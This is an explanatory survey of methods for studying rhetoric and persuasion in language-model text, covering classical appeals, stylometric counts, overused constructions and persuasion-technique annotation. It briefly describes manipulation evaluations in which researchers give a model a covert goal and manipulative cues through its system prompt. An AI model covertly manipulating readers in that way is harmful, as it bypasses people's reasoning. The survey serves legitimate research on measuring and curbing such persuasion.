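# Methods for studying the rhetoric and persuasive style of language model outputs

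## What counts as rhetoric in a language model's text

Rhetoric is the use of language to persuade. People have studied it since antiquity, in speeches, sermons and advertisements, and researchers now study it in text produced by language models. They examine how a chatbot's answers support a claim, which sides of an issue they emphasize, how certain they sound, and whether they change readers' minds. Methods include counting words and grammatical constructions, labeling rhetorical techniques, comparing texts that share the same content, and running experiments with readers.

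A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces prose by making that prediction repeatedly. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that teaches the model to follow requests and give answers people prefer. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to respond to. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator supplies before the user writes anything, such as to keep answers short or to recommend one company's products. Instruction tuning and both kinds of prompt affect the model's wording. The same model can produce a flat summary under one prompt and sales copy under another, so a finding about "the style of a model" is about that model under a particular set of instructions.

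More than a billion people use language models, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). Regulators have begun to ask how this text affects readers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that providers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to demand documentation from providers and run its own evaluations (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Developers have started to publish measurements too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods behind the manipulation results that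 Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 3 model. It defines manipulation, roughly, as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, and describes standards for evaluating it as still at an early stage.

### The basic terms, applied to an invented passage

The following passage is invented. It imitates a chatbot's reply to someone who has complained of being tired at work.

> You're not just tired, you're running on empty. Surveys suggest that four in ten office workers feel the same. A standing desk may help, and most people who try one never go back.

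A *rhetorical device* is a recognisable form of expression, such as a list of three or a contrast of the form "not X but Y". The opening sentence contains such a contrast and a fuel-gauge metaphor. Devices belong to the wording, so rewriting the sentence as "You are very tired" removes both but keeps most of the claim.

A *persuasion technique* is a way of moving a reader towards a belief or action, such as citing evidence, appealing to fear or pointing to what others do. Paraphrasing a text usually doesn't change its techniques. For example, "Few users return to their old desks" shares almost no words with the end of the invented passage, but it makes the same appeal to what other people do.

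A *stance marker* is a word or phrase that shows how strongly the writer is committed to a claim. "Suggest" and "may" are hedges, which weaken the commitment, while "never" strengthens it. Here, the claim that a standing desk helps is hedged, but the claim about satisfied converts, which is the most persuasive part, is not.

*Framing* is selecting and emphasizing some aspects of a matter so that one reading of it seems natural. The invented passage makes furniture seem the obvious remedy for tiredness at work by leaving out other possible causes, such as poor sleep, long hours, illness or a bad manager. No single word creates this effect, so an analyst can see it only by considering what the writer could have included instead.

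| Words in the passage | What an analyst would mark | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "not just tired, you're running on empty" | Contrast, with a metaphor | Rhetorical device |
| "Surveys suggest that four in ten office workers" | Statistic with no named source | Persuasion technique (citing evidence) |
| "suggest", "may" | Hedges | Stance markers |
| "most people who try one never go back" | Appeal to what others do | Persuasion technique |
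| The whole passage | Tiredness as a problem that furniture solves | Framing |

*Persuasive style* covers all the devices, techniques, framing and stance in that table, whatever their effect. *Persuasive effect* is the measured change in readers' beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group, and it can't be inferred from anything in the table.

Some features are harder to label than the markup suggests. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, discuss a similar reply, written for a student with depression. They label its statement that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode as social proof, meaning an appeal to what others do or feel, and its figure for rising demand for campus counselling as evidence. By that reasoning, the survey sentence in the invented passage deserves both labels, because its statistic also assures the reader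 that many colleagues feel the same way. Hedges are hard to label because their effect may vary. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, present a scoring tool in which hedges lower a text's score for authority. This follows a long tradition of treating hedges as powerless speech, but a careful "may" could equally make a writer seem more honest.

### Reason, character and emotion

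The oldest scheme still in regular use is Aristotle's, from the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* sets out his three means of persuasion: the argument (*logos*), the character of the speaker (*ethos*) and the emotional state of the hearer (*pathos*). Aristotle doesn't defend the number three at length, but it probably rests on his remark that a speech involves a subject, a speaker and a listener, each of which can contribute to persuasion in its own way.

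The appeal to reason works by proving something or seeming to prove it. Aristotle includes fallacies in it because they persuade just as well when nobody notices them. He also says that speakers should argue from premises the audience already accepts, and can leave some of them unspoken. The last sentence of the invented passage works only if the reader supplies the premise that people stick with things that do them good.

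For the appeal to character, speakers must show competence, virtue and good will, and they must show them through what they say. A good reputation acquired beforehand does not count as part of the art. This restriction suits the analysis of text very well, because an analyst with only a page to go on can look for signs of competence or good will in the wording and set aside whatever readers already think of the source. (An experiment with real readers cannot set it aside.)

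In Aristotle's account, emotions depend on what people believe. Anger is a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants to make listeners angry must convince them that someone has slighted them. An emotional appeal can therefore contain factual claims and stay entirely on topic.

Gong and colleagues build their tool on this scheme. They sort 15 dimensions of text under the three appeals: five under reason (including evidence and specificity), four under character (such as politeness) and six under emotion (such as urgency). Their opening example compares two arguments against plastic pollution that reach the same conclusion, one using statistics and a cited institution, the other using threat and urgency. A single persuasiveness score would not show this difference. Gong and colleagues also warn that their evidence score detects cues such as numbers, names and attributions, and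 does not establish whether a claim is true. For example, "four in ten office workers" would count towards the score even though the figure is made up.

### Scrutiny and surface cues

Aristotle's scheme classifies appeals, while the most influential modern theory describes how readers respond to them. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) seek to explain why decades of experiments had produced contradictory results. An expert source, for instance, sometimes increased agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes backfired. They explain these differences through *elaboration*, the extent to which a person scrutinises the arguments in a message that bear on the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum from none to complete and depends on both motivation and ability, so a reader must care about the issue and know enough to assess the arguments.

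Near the high end of the continuum, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, in which readers weigh the arguments and change their minds if their thoughts about them are mostly favourable. Near the low end, it takes the peripheral route, in which a cue such as an attractive speaker or the number of reasons given shifts the attitude without any scrutiny of the case. Cues matter more as scrutiny falls and less as it rises. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-argument.

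Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed 160 students a magazine advertisement for an invented razor. They randomly assigned the students to versions with strong or weak arguments and with celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. To give half the students a reason to care, they told them that the razor would soon be on sale locally and that they could choose a razor to take home. The quality of the arguments made more difference to these students, while the celebrities made more difference to the others. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found a similar pattern: readers who expected to discuss a message's topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them.

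In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature of a text can persuade by either route, depending on the reader. The model therefore does not support sorting features in advance, with statistics as central and warmth or urgency as peripheral, though Gong and colleagues come close to doing so when they link their dimensions of reason to the central route. Petty and Cacioppo discuss a cigarette advertisement that combines mountain scenery with a list of "20 reasons" to buy. An older smoker worried about tar may read the reasons and weigh them, while a teenage non-smoker may only notice that there are twenty, in which case the list works as a peripheral cue. The scenery can also be a cue, but for a teenage smoker who cares about image it is relevant information about the product. The same researchers had run into this problem by accident in an earlier experiment, where the attractiveness of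 the people endorsing a shampoo mattered just as much to involved students as to uninvolved ones, perhaps because good hair is evidence about shampoo.

The route therefore depends on the reader and the occasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly notes that the two-route model describes how the target of persuasion processes a message and does not cover the persuader's abilities. Some psychologists reject the split, including Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue for a single route. Text analysts don't need to settle this dispute, because in either case they cannot tell from the words "four in ten office workers" whether a reader will check the figure or simply be reassured by the presence of a number.

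### The text, the attempt and the change in the reader

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "persuasion". For Petty and Cacioppo it means any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, so a message that changes nobody has not persuaded. Poungpeth and colleagues define it as communication *intended* to shift beliefs, opinions or attitudes, so an attempt counts even if it fails. But they measure features of the text, counting persuasion techniques in replies to everyday questions where nobody asked for persuasion, and they find at least one in nearly every reply. Effects, attempts and textual features are all reasonable things to study, but evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

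The text is the easiest to study because the analyst can read it directly. An attempt is harder to identify, especially for a program whose intentions, if it has any, are disputed. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoid the dispute by defining an attempt as content with the *apparent* goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. Analysts can also look for the goal in the model's instructions. Akbulut and colleagues write system prompts that give the model a covert goal, and in one condition the prompt also specifies which manipulative cues to use. The two approaches can give different results. If a model produced the invented passage without being instructed to sell anything, the passage would still look like an attempt under the first definition, but the instructions would contain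 no evidence of one.

The effect requires readers, and a control group. Akbulut and colleagues ask participants to place their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk with a model for at least five exchanges, and then ask again. In its simplest form the calculation is

effect = (after − before, among those who talked with the model) − (after − before, in the control group).

If the first group moves 12 points and the control group moves 7, the effect is the difference, 5 points. In this design, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Using a control group that had read nothing would instead measure the effect of a conversation compared with no reading, which would probably be larger.

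Suppose someone who is undecided about a charge for driving into a city centre receives two replies. One lists true facts about traffic, bus times and where the money goes. The other describes a child reaching for an inhaler at a bus stop and begs the reader to act before another winter. Someone marking up style would find far more in the second reply, and someone looking for an attempt to persuade would find it there immediately. The list may still be what changes the reader's mind, even if the model that wrote it was only asked for information.

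Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments on political persuasion in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its responses were, rather than on personalisation or model size. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of that research from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. The experiments concerned conversations about politics, and they do not settle whether a bare list of facts persuades better than a moving story on a given question. They do rule out using emotional language as a proxy for persuasive effect. A list of facts is still rhetorical, since citing evidence is a persuasion technique and choosing which true facts to include is framing, but it has few features that a reader would notice as rhetorical.

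The gap between rhetoric and its effects also appears when researchers measure both in the same study. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. This finding is consistent with Aristotle's definition of rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in a given case. He compared the rhetorician to a physician, who can master medicine without curing every patient.

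An attempt to persuade can even backfire. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, under what psychologists call the persuasion knowledge model, people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. The same invented passage might therefore move someone who takes it for friendly advice and annoy someone who knows that a furniture shop runs the chatbot. Experimenters also have difficulty isolating the effect of wording because, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, it is hard to produce texts that differ only in how persuasive they are. An experimenter who removed the survey sentence to make the passage less persuasive would also remove a claim about how common tiredness is.

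## Style as the frequency of words, constructions and figures of speech

The simplest way to study style is to count how often a writer uses each word, grammatical construction or figure of speech, and to compare those frequencies with those in another body of writing. Style in this sense is a pattern of frequencies, so a single sentence has no style. "You're not just tired, you're running on empty" is ordinary English, and it is evidence about a model's style only if the model produces such contrasts more or less often than other writers do in similar circumstances.

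### From counts to rates

Researchers start with two corpora (collections of texts), one by people and one by a model, that match as closely as possible in topic, genre and length. Software then tags every instance of the features under study, such as hedges or past-tense verbs. Longer texts contain more of everything, so researchers convert each count to a rate:

rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × count ÷ number of words.

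A model that writes 36 hedges in 6,000 words has a rate of 6 per 1,000 words. If people writing on the same topics produce 40 hedges in 10,000 words, their rate is 4 per 1,000. The model therefore hedges 1.5 times as often, although its raw count is lower.

Matching the human and model corpora is harder than counting features in them. If the human texts are newspaper reports and the model's texts are chat replies, genre may explain any difference between them. One solution is to split a human text in two, give the model the first part, ask it to continue in the same style, and compare its continuation with the original second part.

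### Biber's dimensions of register

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation, such as a courtroom speech or a text message to a friend. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and used a statistical technique called factor analysis to group features whose frequencies rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts. He found six groups, which he called *dimensions*, and named each after the function its features usually serve.

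| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Typical features of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "you", "I think" |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "she", "they" |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference | Explicit reference | "Here", "yesterday" |
| 4 | Overt expression of persuasion | Neutral exposition | "Should", "if", "urge" |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, "therefore" |
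| 6 | Composed on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses after verbs |

To score a new text on a dimension, an analyst measures how far each feature's rate lies from the average, multiplies that distance by the feature's weight and adds up the results. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses Biber's published weights, which lets researchers compare scores across studies.

The fourth dimension is a narrow measure of persuasion. "You should see a doctor if the rash spreads" scores high, though most people would call it plain advice. The strongest appeal in the standing-desk passage, "most people who try one never go back", adds almost nothing to its score. "Suggest" is on Biber's list of persuasive verbs, but in that passage it is only a hedge.

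Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied the six dimensions to continuations by 16 models. People's own style changes as a text goes on, so they used that change as a yardstick. For each dimension they calculated

b = (average gap between human and model second parts) ÷ (standard error of the gap between human first and second parts).

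A large b means that the model's continuation differs from the human one by much more than human texts normally drift. Most models moved English texts towards informational prose and explicit reference, though they imitated narrative fairly well. The gaps were much larger in Czech. The human texts also became more informational in their second parts and shifted considerably on the persuasion dimension. A researcher who compared a model's continuation with the opening of the human text would wrongly attribute some of that drift to the model.

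### Burrows' Delta

Biber's method gives several scores that an analyst can interpret. Burrows' Delta gives a single number for the distance between two texts. John Burrows, a literary scholar, proposed it in 2002 as a way to identify the author of a disputed text. It uses very common words such as "the" and "and", whose rates depend less on the topic than those of nouns or adjectives do. For n such words,

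z_i(A) = (f_i(A) − μ_i) ÷ σ_i

Δ(A, B) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

Here f_i(A) is the rate of word i in text A, while μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that word's rate across a reference corpus. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' word rates, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an anonymous essay is closer to a student's earlier work or to the output of a certain model. These invented rates are per 1,000 words:

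| Word | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Anonymous essay | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 38 | 28 | 39 |
| not | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The essay's z-scores are −1.0, 1.6 and −1.0. The student's are 0, −0.4 and 1.0, and the model's are −0.5, 1.8 and −1.5.

Δ(essay, student) = (1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 1.67

Δ(essay, model) = (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.40

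The essay is much closer to the model. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps "the" from outweighing rarer words, so a gap of 4 in "not" counts as much as a gap of 10 in "and". A real analysis would use far more words, but one candidate would still come out nearest even if the true author were not among the candidates. Delta also doesn't explain the difference, so the analyst has to go back to the individual words.

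### Instruction tuning and noun-heavy prose

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used the continuation design on a large scale in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and had six models continue the first chunk. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each before and after instruction tuning. After removing refusals and unusable answers, the researchers had 8,290 texts with continuations from all six models.

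GPT-4o differed from the human writers most clearly in these constructions:

| Construction | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on her stick, she crossed the road" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the plan failed surprised nobody" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the implementation of the policy" | 2.1 times |
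| Phrasal coordination | "clear and simple" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "the window was broken" | About half |

The overused constructions are typical of dense, informational writing. The instruction-tuned Llama models overused them too, while the base models (the versions before tuning) used them at rates much closer to human ones. Larger models did not match human style any better than smaller ones. The base and tuned versions of Llama share their original training text, so that text alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI has not released an untuned GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for that model.

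Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier on Biber's features to identify which of seven sources (humans and the six models) had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

The differences in vocabulary were larger but need more careful interpretation. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. The smaller base Llama used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated the name 308 times. One tuned Llama had a high rate of "continuation" only because some of its replies opened by announcing a continuation of the text. Counting how many documents contain a word shows whether its high rate comes from just a few of them. This is not the case for "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs.

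Later work found a similar shift in essays that people wrote with a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that these essays had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, compared with essays that people wrote alone.

### A narrower range of registers

A model could match the human average on every feature without varying its style from one occasion to the next. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested this with 50 student essays, 50 Wikipedia entries and 200 texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics in late 2023. They measured 27 function words, such as "of" and "that", and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation among the texts.

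On the main pattern, human essays differed sharply from human Wikipedia entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable when the prompts asked for 1,000 words, and both resembled human Wikipedia entries more than human essays. ChatGPT's texts varied less than human texts between registers, but about as much within each register.

ChatGPT also used more nouns and more adjectives before nouns than people did, and fewer past-tense verbs, adverbs and third-person pronouns. Eighteen of its 50 most common words were content words, such as "ethical" and "education", compared with two of the 50 most common words in human writing ("people" and "other"). Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model may avoid tense and related parts of grammar because it cannot judge whether statements are true. The Llama results make this doubtful, because a base model is no better at judging truth than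 its tuned version, yet its grammar is much closer to that of human writing.

The result also depended on the prompt. One set of prompts told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay. Another asked for a college argumentative essay without specifying a length. With the second set, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries did differ on the main pattern, though less than those written by people.

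### Stock phrases

Readers notice repeated phrasing in model prose that a list of grammatical features will miss. Researchers can measure this repetition with *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words, by dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number. "Of the people, by the people, for the people" has nine words, five of them different, a ratio of 0.56. It has eight two-word sequences, six of them different, a ratio of 0.75. A lower ratio means more repetition. Ratios also fall as texts get longer, so researchers should compare only texts of similar length.

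In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared about eight million words from various models with about eight million written by people. For four-word sequences, the ratio of distinct sequences to total sequences was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people. Massaro also plotted the frequency of each sequence against its rank on logarithmic scales, where a steeper line means that a few common phrases account for more of the text. The slope for four-word sequences was −0.38 for the models and −0.18 for people. The relative gap was much smaller for single words. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' corpus and 870 times in the human one.

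Reducing words to their dictionary forms made almost no difference to the gap. This contradicted a second prediction by Massaro, who expected the gap to grow because a model might repeat a stock phrase with small changes, such as "begins to" for "began to".

Massaro also compared a 2022 memoir by ChatGPT with a similar length of *The Education of Henry Adams*. This comparison is much weaker, because Adams was an unusually accomplished stylist and the memoir's most repeated phrase, "as an AI", which appears 110 times, reflects its subject. The large corpora have a similar problem if many of the model texts answer the same prompts, since answers to the same question tend to share phrases. Massaro concludes that people express more ideas than models in the same number of words. This assumes that different strings of words express different ideas, which is false, since a paraphrase expresses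 the same idea in different words.

### The "not X but Y" correction

*Epanorthosis* is a figure of speech from classical rhetoric in which speakers revise what they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Cicero complains that the conspirator Catiline is still alive, then interrupts himself to add that Catiline even comes into the Senate. In chatbot prose the figure often sounds like an advertisement, as in "This isn't a gym. It's a second home."

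For *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) wrote a program that searches English text for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". The model texts came from three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), given prompts that named a genre and never mentioned rhetoric. Boggia's Epanorthosis Index is the rate of these constructions in the models' texts divided by the human rate for the same genre.

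| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Claude's rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Promotional text | No baseline | 26.4 | – |

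The clearest results are overuse in oratory (p = 0.03) and underuse in informal answers (p = 0.05). The two larger models account for the overuse, with rates of 37 and 46, while Haiku's rate of 15 matches the human one. Boggia ran seven tests, and neither result remains significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

The program's errors are a more serious problem. Boggia and a second annotator labelled 206 Italian passages by hand to check an Italian version of the basic "not … but" search. They often disagreed about what counted as a genuine correction, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After they settled their disagreements, 82% of the program's hits in model text were genuine, but only 17% of its hits in human text were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The program also missed about half of the genuine cases.

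If the English program makes similar errors, the true human rates are far lower than those in the table. Equal counts could then correspond to a nearly fivefold difference in genuine corrections (0.82 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.8), assuming the program misses the same share in both kinds of text. Most of the apparent underuse in informal answers could also disappear. Multiplying the whole table by 4.8 would be a mistake, because only 26 of the hand-labelled passages came from models and nobody has validated the English program. Still, the near-equal rates for journalism and essays are weak evidence that Claude and people use the figure equally often.

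#### Where the figure comes from

Boggia proposes two main causes and a third factor that amplifies them. Training text from the web contains a lot of sales copy and motivational writing, where the figure is common. During preference tuning, people rank alternative answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer, which may be those that sound confident and emphatic. Finally, a model produces text from left to right and cannot delete a flourish before the reader sees it. Boggia considers preference tuning the most likely main cause but did not test this against a base model.

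Two later papers provide better evidence. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". In answers containing the phrase, they reordered it as "Y, not X", which keeps the content. They scored both versions with five *reward models*, programs that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. Three of the five favoured the original order in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties, even where the context did not call for a correction. Another favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that open reward models favoured the related English construction "X rather than Y", as did people and models rating answers for preference data.

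This suggests that preference tuning plays an important role, though it may not be the only source. Peng and colleagues also tracked open-weight models through the stages of training. The Mandarin figure tended to become more frequent during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, as well as during preference tuning.

#### How well the remedies worked

Boggia tested several remedies in Italian. Two of them use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and scale up or down.

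| Remedy | Rate per 10,000 words, before and after |
|---|---|
| One-line instruction to avoid the figure | Oratory 39.6 → 10.9; argument 56.9 → 17.2; promotional text 32.3 → 16.8 |
| Generate six answers and keep the one with the lowest rate | 59.9 → 20.9 |
| Ask for a second draft without the figure | 59.9 → 0 |
| Adapter trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 60.3 → 68.9 |
| Adapter trained on plain answers, full strength | 75.4 → 1.7 |
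| Adapter trained on plain answers, three-quarters strength (separate run) | 61.4 → 6.7 |

With the one-line instruction, the simplest remedy, Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure and Haiku used it about half as often. The drop in promotional text could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.43). Training on preference pairs had the opposite of the intended effect, although the adapter had learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

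Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre, since corrections are often useful. The available Italian baselines are about 12 for argument and 14 for oratory, though the argument baseline comes from a single author. By that standard, the second draft and the full-strength adapter remove too many corrections. At three-quarters strength, the adapter brought argument to 12.3, close to the baseline, but eliminated corrections from oratory. At one-quarter strength, it raised the rate in promotional text from 68.5 to 96.0. A developer would therefore need a different setting for each genre. Boggia checked only informally whether the adapter changed the meaning of the text. Other proposals, such as removing sales copy from the training data or altering the model's internal activity as it writes, remain untested.

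### When a higher frequency is a habit

If a model uses a construction more often than people do, how far that finding applies to AI writing in general depends on which people the model was compared with, the genre, the prompt and the model version.

Recent human writing makes a poor baseline because much of it now contains model output. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-processing research papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. The rate was higher still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts, so using the 2026 papers as the human baseline would greatly underestimate how much the models overuse the phrase. Excluding texts that a model wrote or edited doesn't fully solve the problem, because people pick up the models' vocabulary. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from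 human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became more common in conversational podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Writing on online platforms also became more uniform in its complexity after ChatGPT appeared, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025).

Older texts avoid this contamination, but their style may be dated. Boggia's human orators include Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the difference between the human and model speeches may be due to when they were written. A sensible compromise is to use texts from the last few years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, on the same topics and in the same genre as the model's texts. That baseline will also become dated as the language changes.

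Genre can change the result even with a good baseline. For example, "palpable" is ordinary in a novel but odd in a news report. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers usually distinguished one model's writing from human writing with 93% to 98% accuracy, even on a second large, mixed-genre corpus. Their accuracy fell sharply on academic abstracts by GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on the base Llama models did no better than guessing. Both the genre and the model had changed, so it's unclear which mattered more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), stylistic features also only weakly separated original scientific texts from model-edited ones, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

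Changing the prompt can affect style as much as changing the model. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with a short instruction to continue the text and once with the long system prompt OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short prompt. Changing the amount of randomness in the model's word choice had no systematic effect. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* describes a useful safeguard, which is to generate the corpus again with prompts that differ in order, tone and formality and see whether the result holds.

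Model versions also differ, and the best-known signs of AI writing can disappear quickly. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing agency Graphite, compared recent models' writing with web articles from before ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did, but it used corrective framing, such as "not just" and "rather than", 12 times as often. Claude made "less X, more Y" comparisons at 82 times the human rate, while Gemini overused intensifiers. In Dentella and colleagues' comparison, which used a model from 2023, frequent use of "not" marked the human essays instead. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an update to the Graphite study, which found that Claude Opus 5.5's choice of words was 19% closer to human writing than that of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns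 at least twice as often as people did.

The habits are still real. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six models to imitate individual reviewers, and even then each model's reviews formed a distinct cluster. But a claim about AI writing in general holds only if the same excess appears in models from different developers and persists when the prompt changes.

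### Why a frequent device need not persuade

Many of the features that models overuse have no obvious connection with persuasion. Turning "we implemented the policy" into "the implementation of the policy" makes a sentence denser but gives the reader no new reason to agree. Even a recognised rhetorical device can serve different purposes. "The bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" corrects a mistake when someone has replaced a computer's processor and it is still slow, but it rejects an idea nobody held if the processor has not been mentioned.

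Peng and colleagues built their analysis on this distinction. The five commercial models they studied used the Mandarin figure 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. To separate uses that a plain count would treat alike, the team classified 307 of the models' uses in context. A Claude model supplied the labels, which the team later audited. About 46% of the uses made a real correction, 53% were correct but unnecessary and 1% were wrong. In the human texts, 64% made a real correction and 33% were unnecessary, though this comparison rests on just 33 uses.

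Repetition may also make a device less effective. Zamaraeva and a co-author marked uses of "rather than" that annoyed them, without knowing where each sentence came from. They marked almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. Both already disliked the habit, and a reader can be annoyed but still persuaded, so the result shows only that a common device can irritate some of its intended readers.

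Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest how training could still reward such a device. Raters compare short answers, and a single contrast may make an answer sound more precise. The drawback appears only over a longer text, which the raters never see. Twenty-two of the 2026 papers used "rather than" at least 35 times each.

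## Persuasion techniques and the schemes that classify them

Word counts can reveal a model's verbal habits, but they reveal little about how a passage might persuade. To study that, researchers list persuasion techniques, define each one and mark where it occurs. The lists vary greatly in length. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, note that one author names seven propaganda techniques, another at least 24 and Wikipedia 69. Some authors leave techniques out, and others define one so broadly that it covers several entries on another list. A count of techniques is therefore hard to interpret without the list used to produce it.

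### What a label applies to

A label can apply to a phrase, a sentence, a turn in a conversation or a whole document. Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators mark the exact words in 451 news articles that used any of 18 techniques. The marked fragments averaged 47 characters, less than half the length of an average sentence. Loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional implications, averaged 24 characters, while appeals to authority averaged 131 and often ran past the end of a sentence.

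The share of text units that contain a persuasion technique rises with the length of the unit. If each sentence a model writes has an independent 20% chance of containing a technique, about 89% of its ten-sentence replies will contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Nearly every reply can therefore contain a technique even when the prose is fairly plain, and a model can raise its per-reply rate by writing longer replies.

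Annotators need context even when they label only short phrases. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, marked phrases in parliamentary debates and social media posts, then converted the marks into sentence labels. Their annotators had trouble with straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's view) because they had to remember what the opponent had said earlier. In a chat, the original statement may be several turns back.

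Labels can also overlap. In an example from *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the phrase "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" is an exaggeration, and its last three words are also loaded language. Researchers who allow only one label per phrase need a rule for choosing it, while those who allow several will have more labels than persuasive passages.

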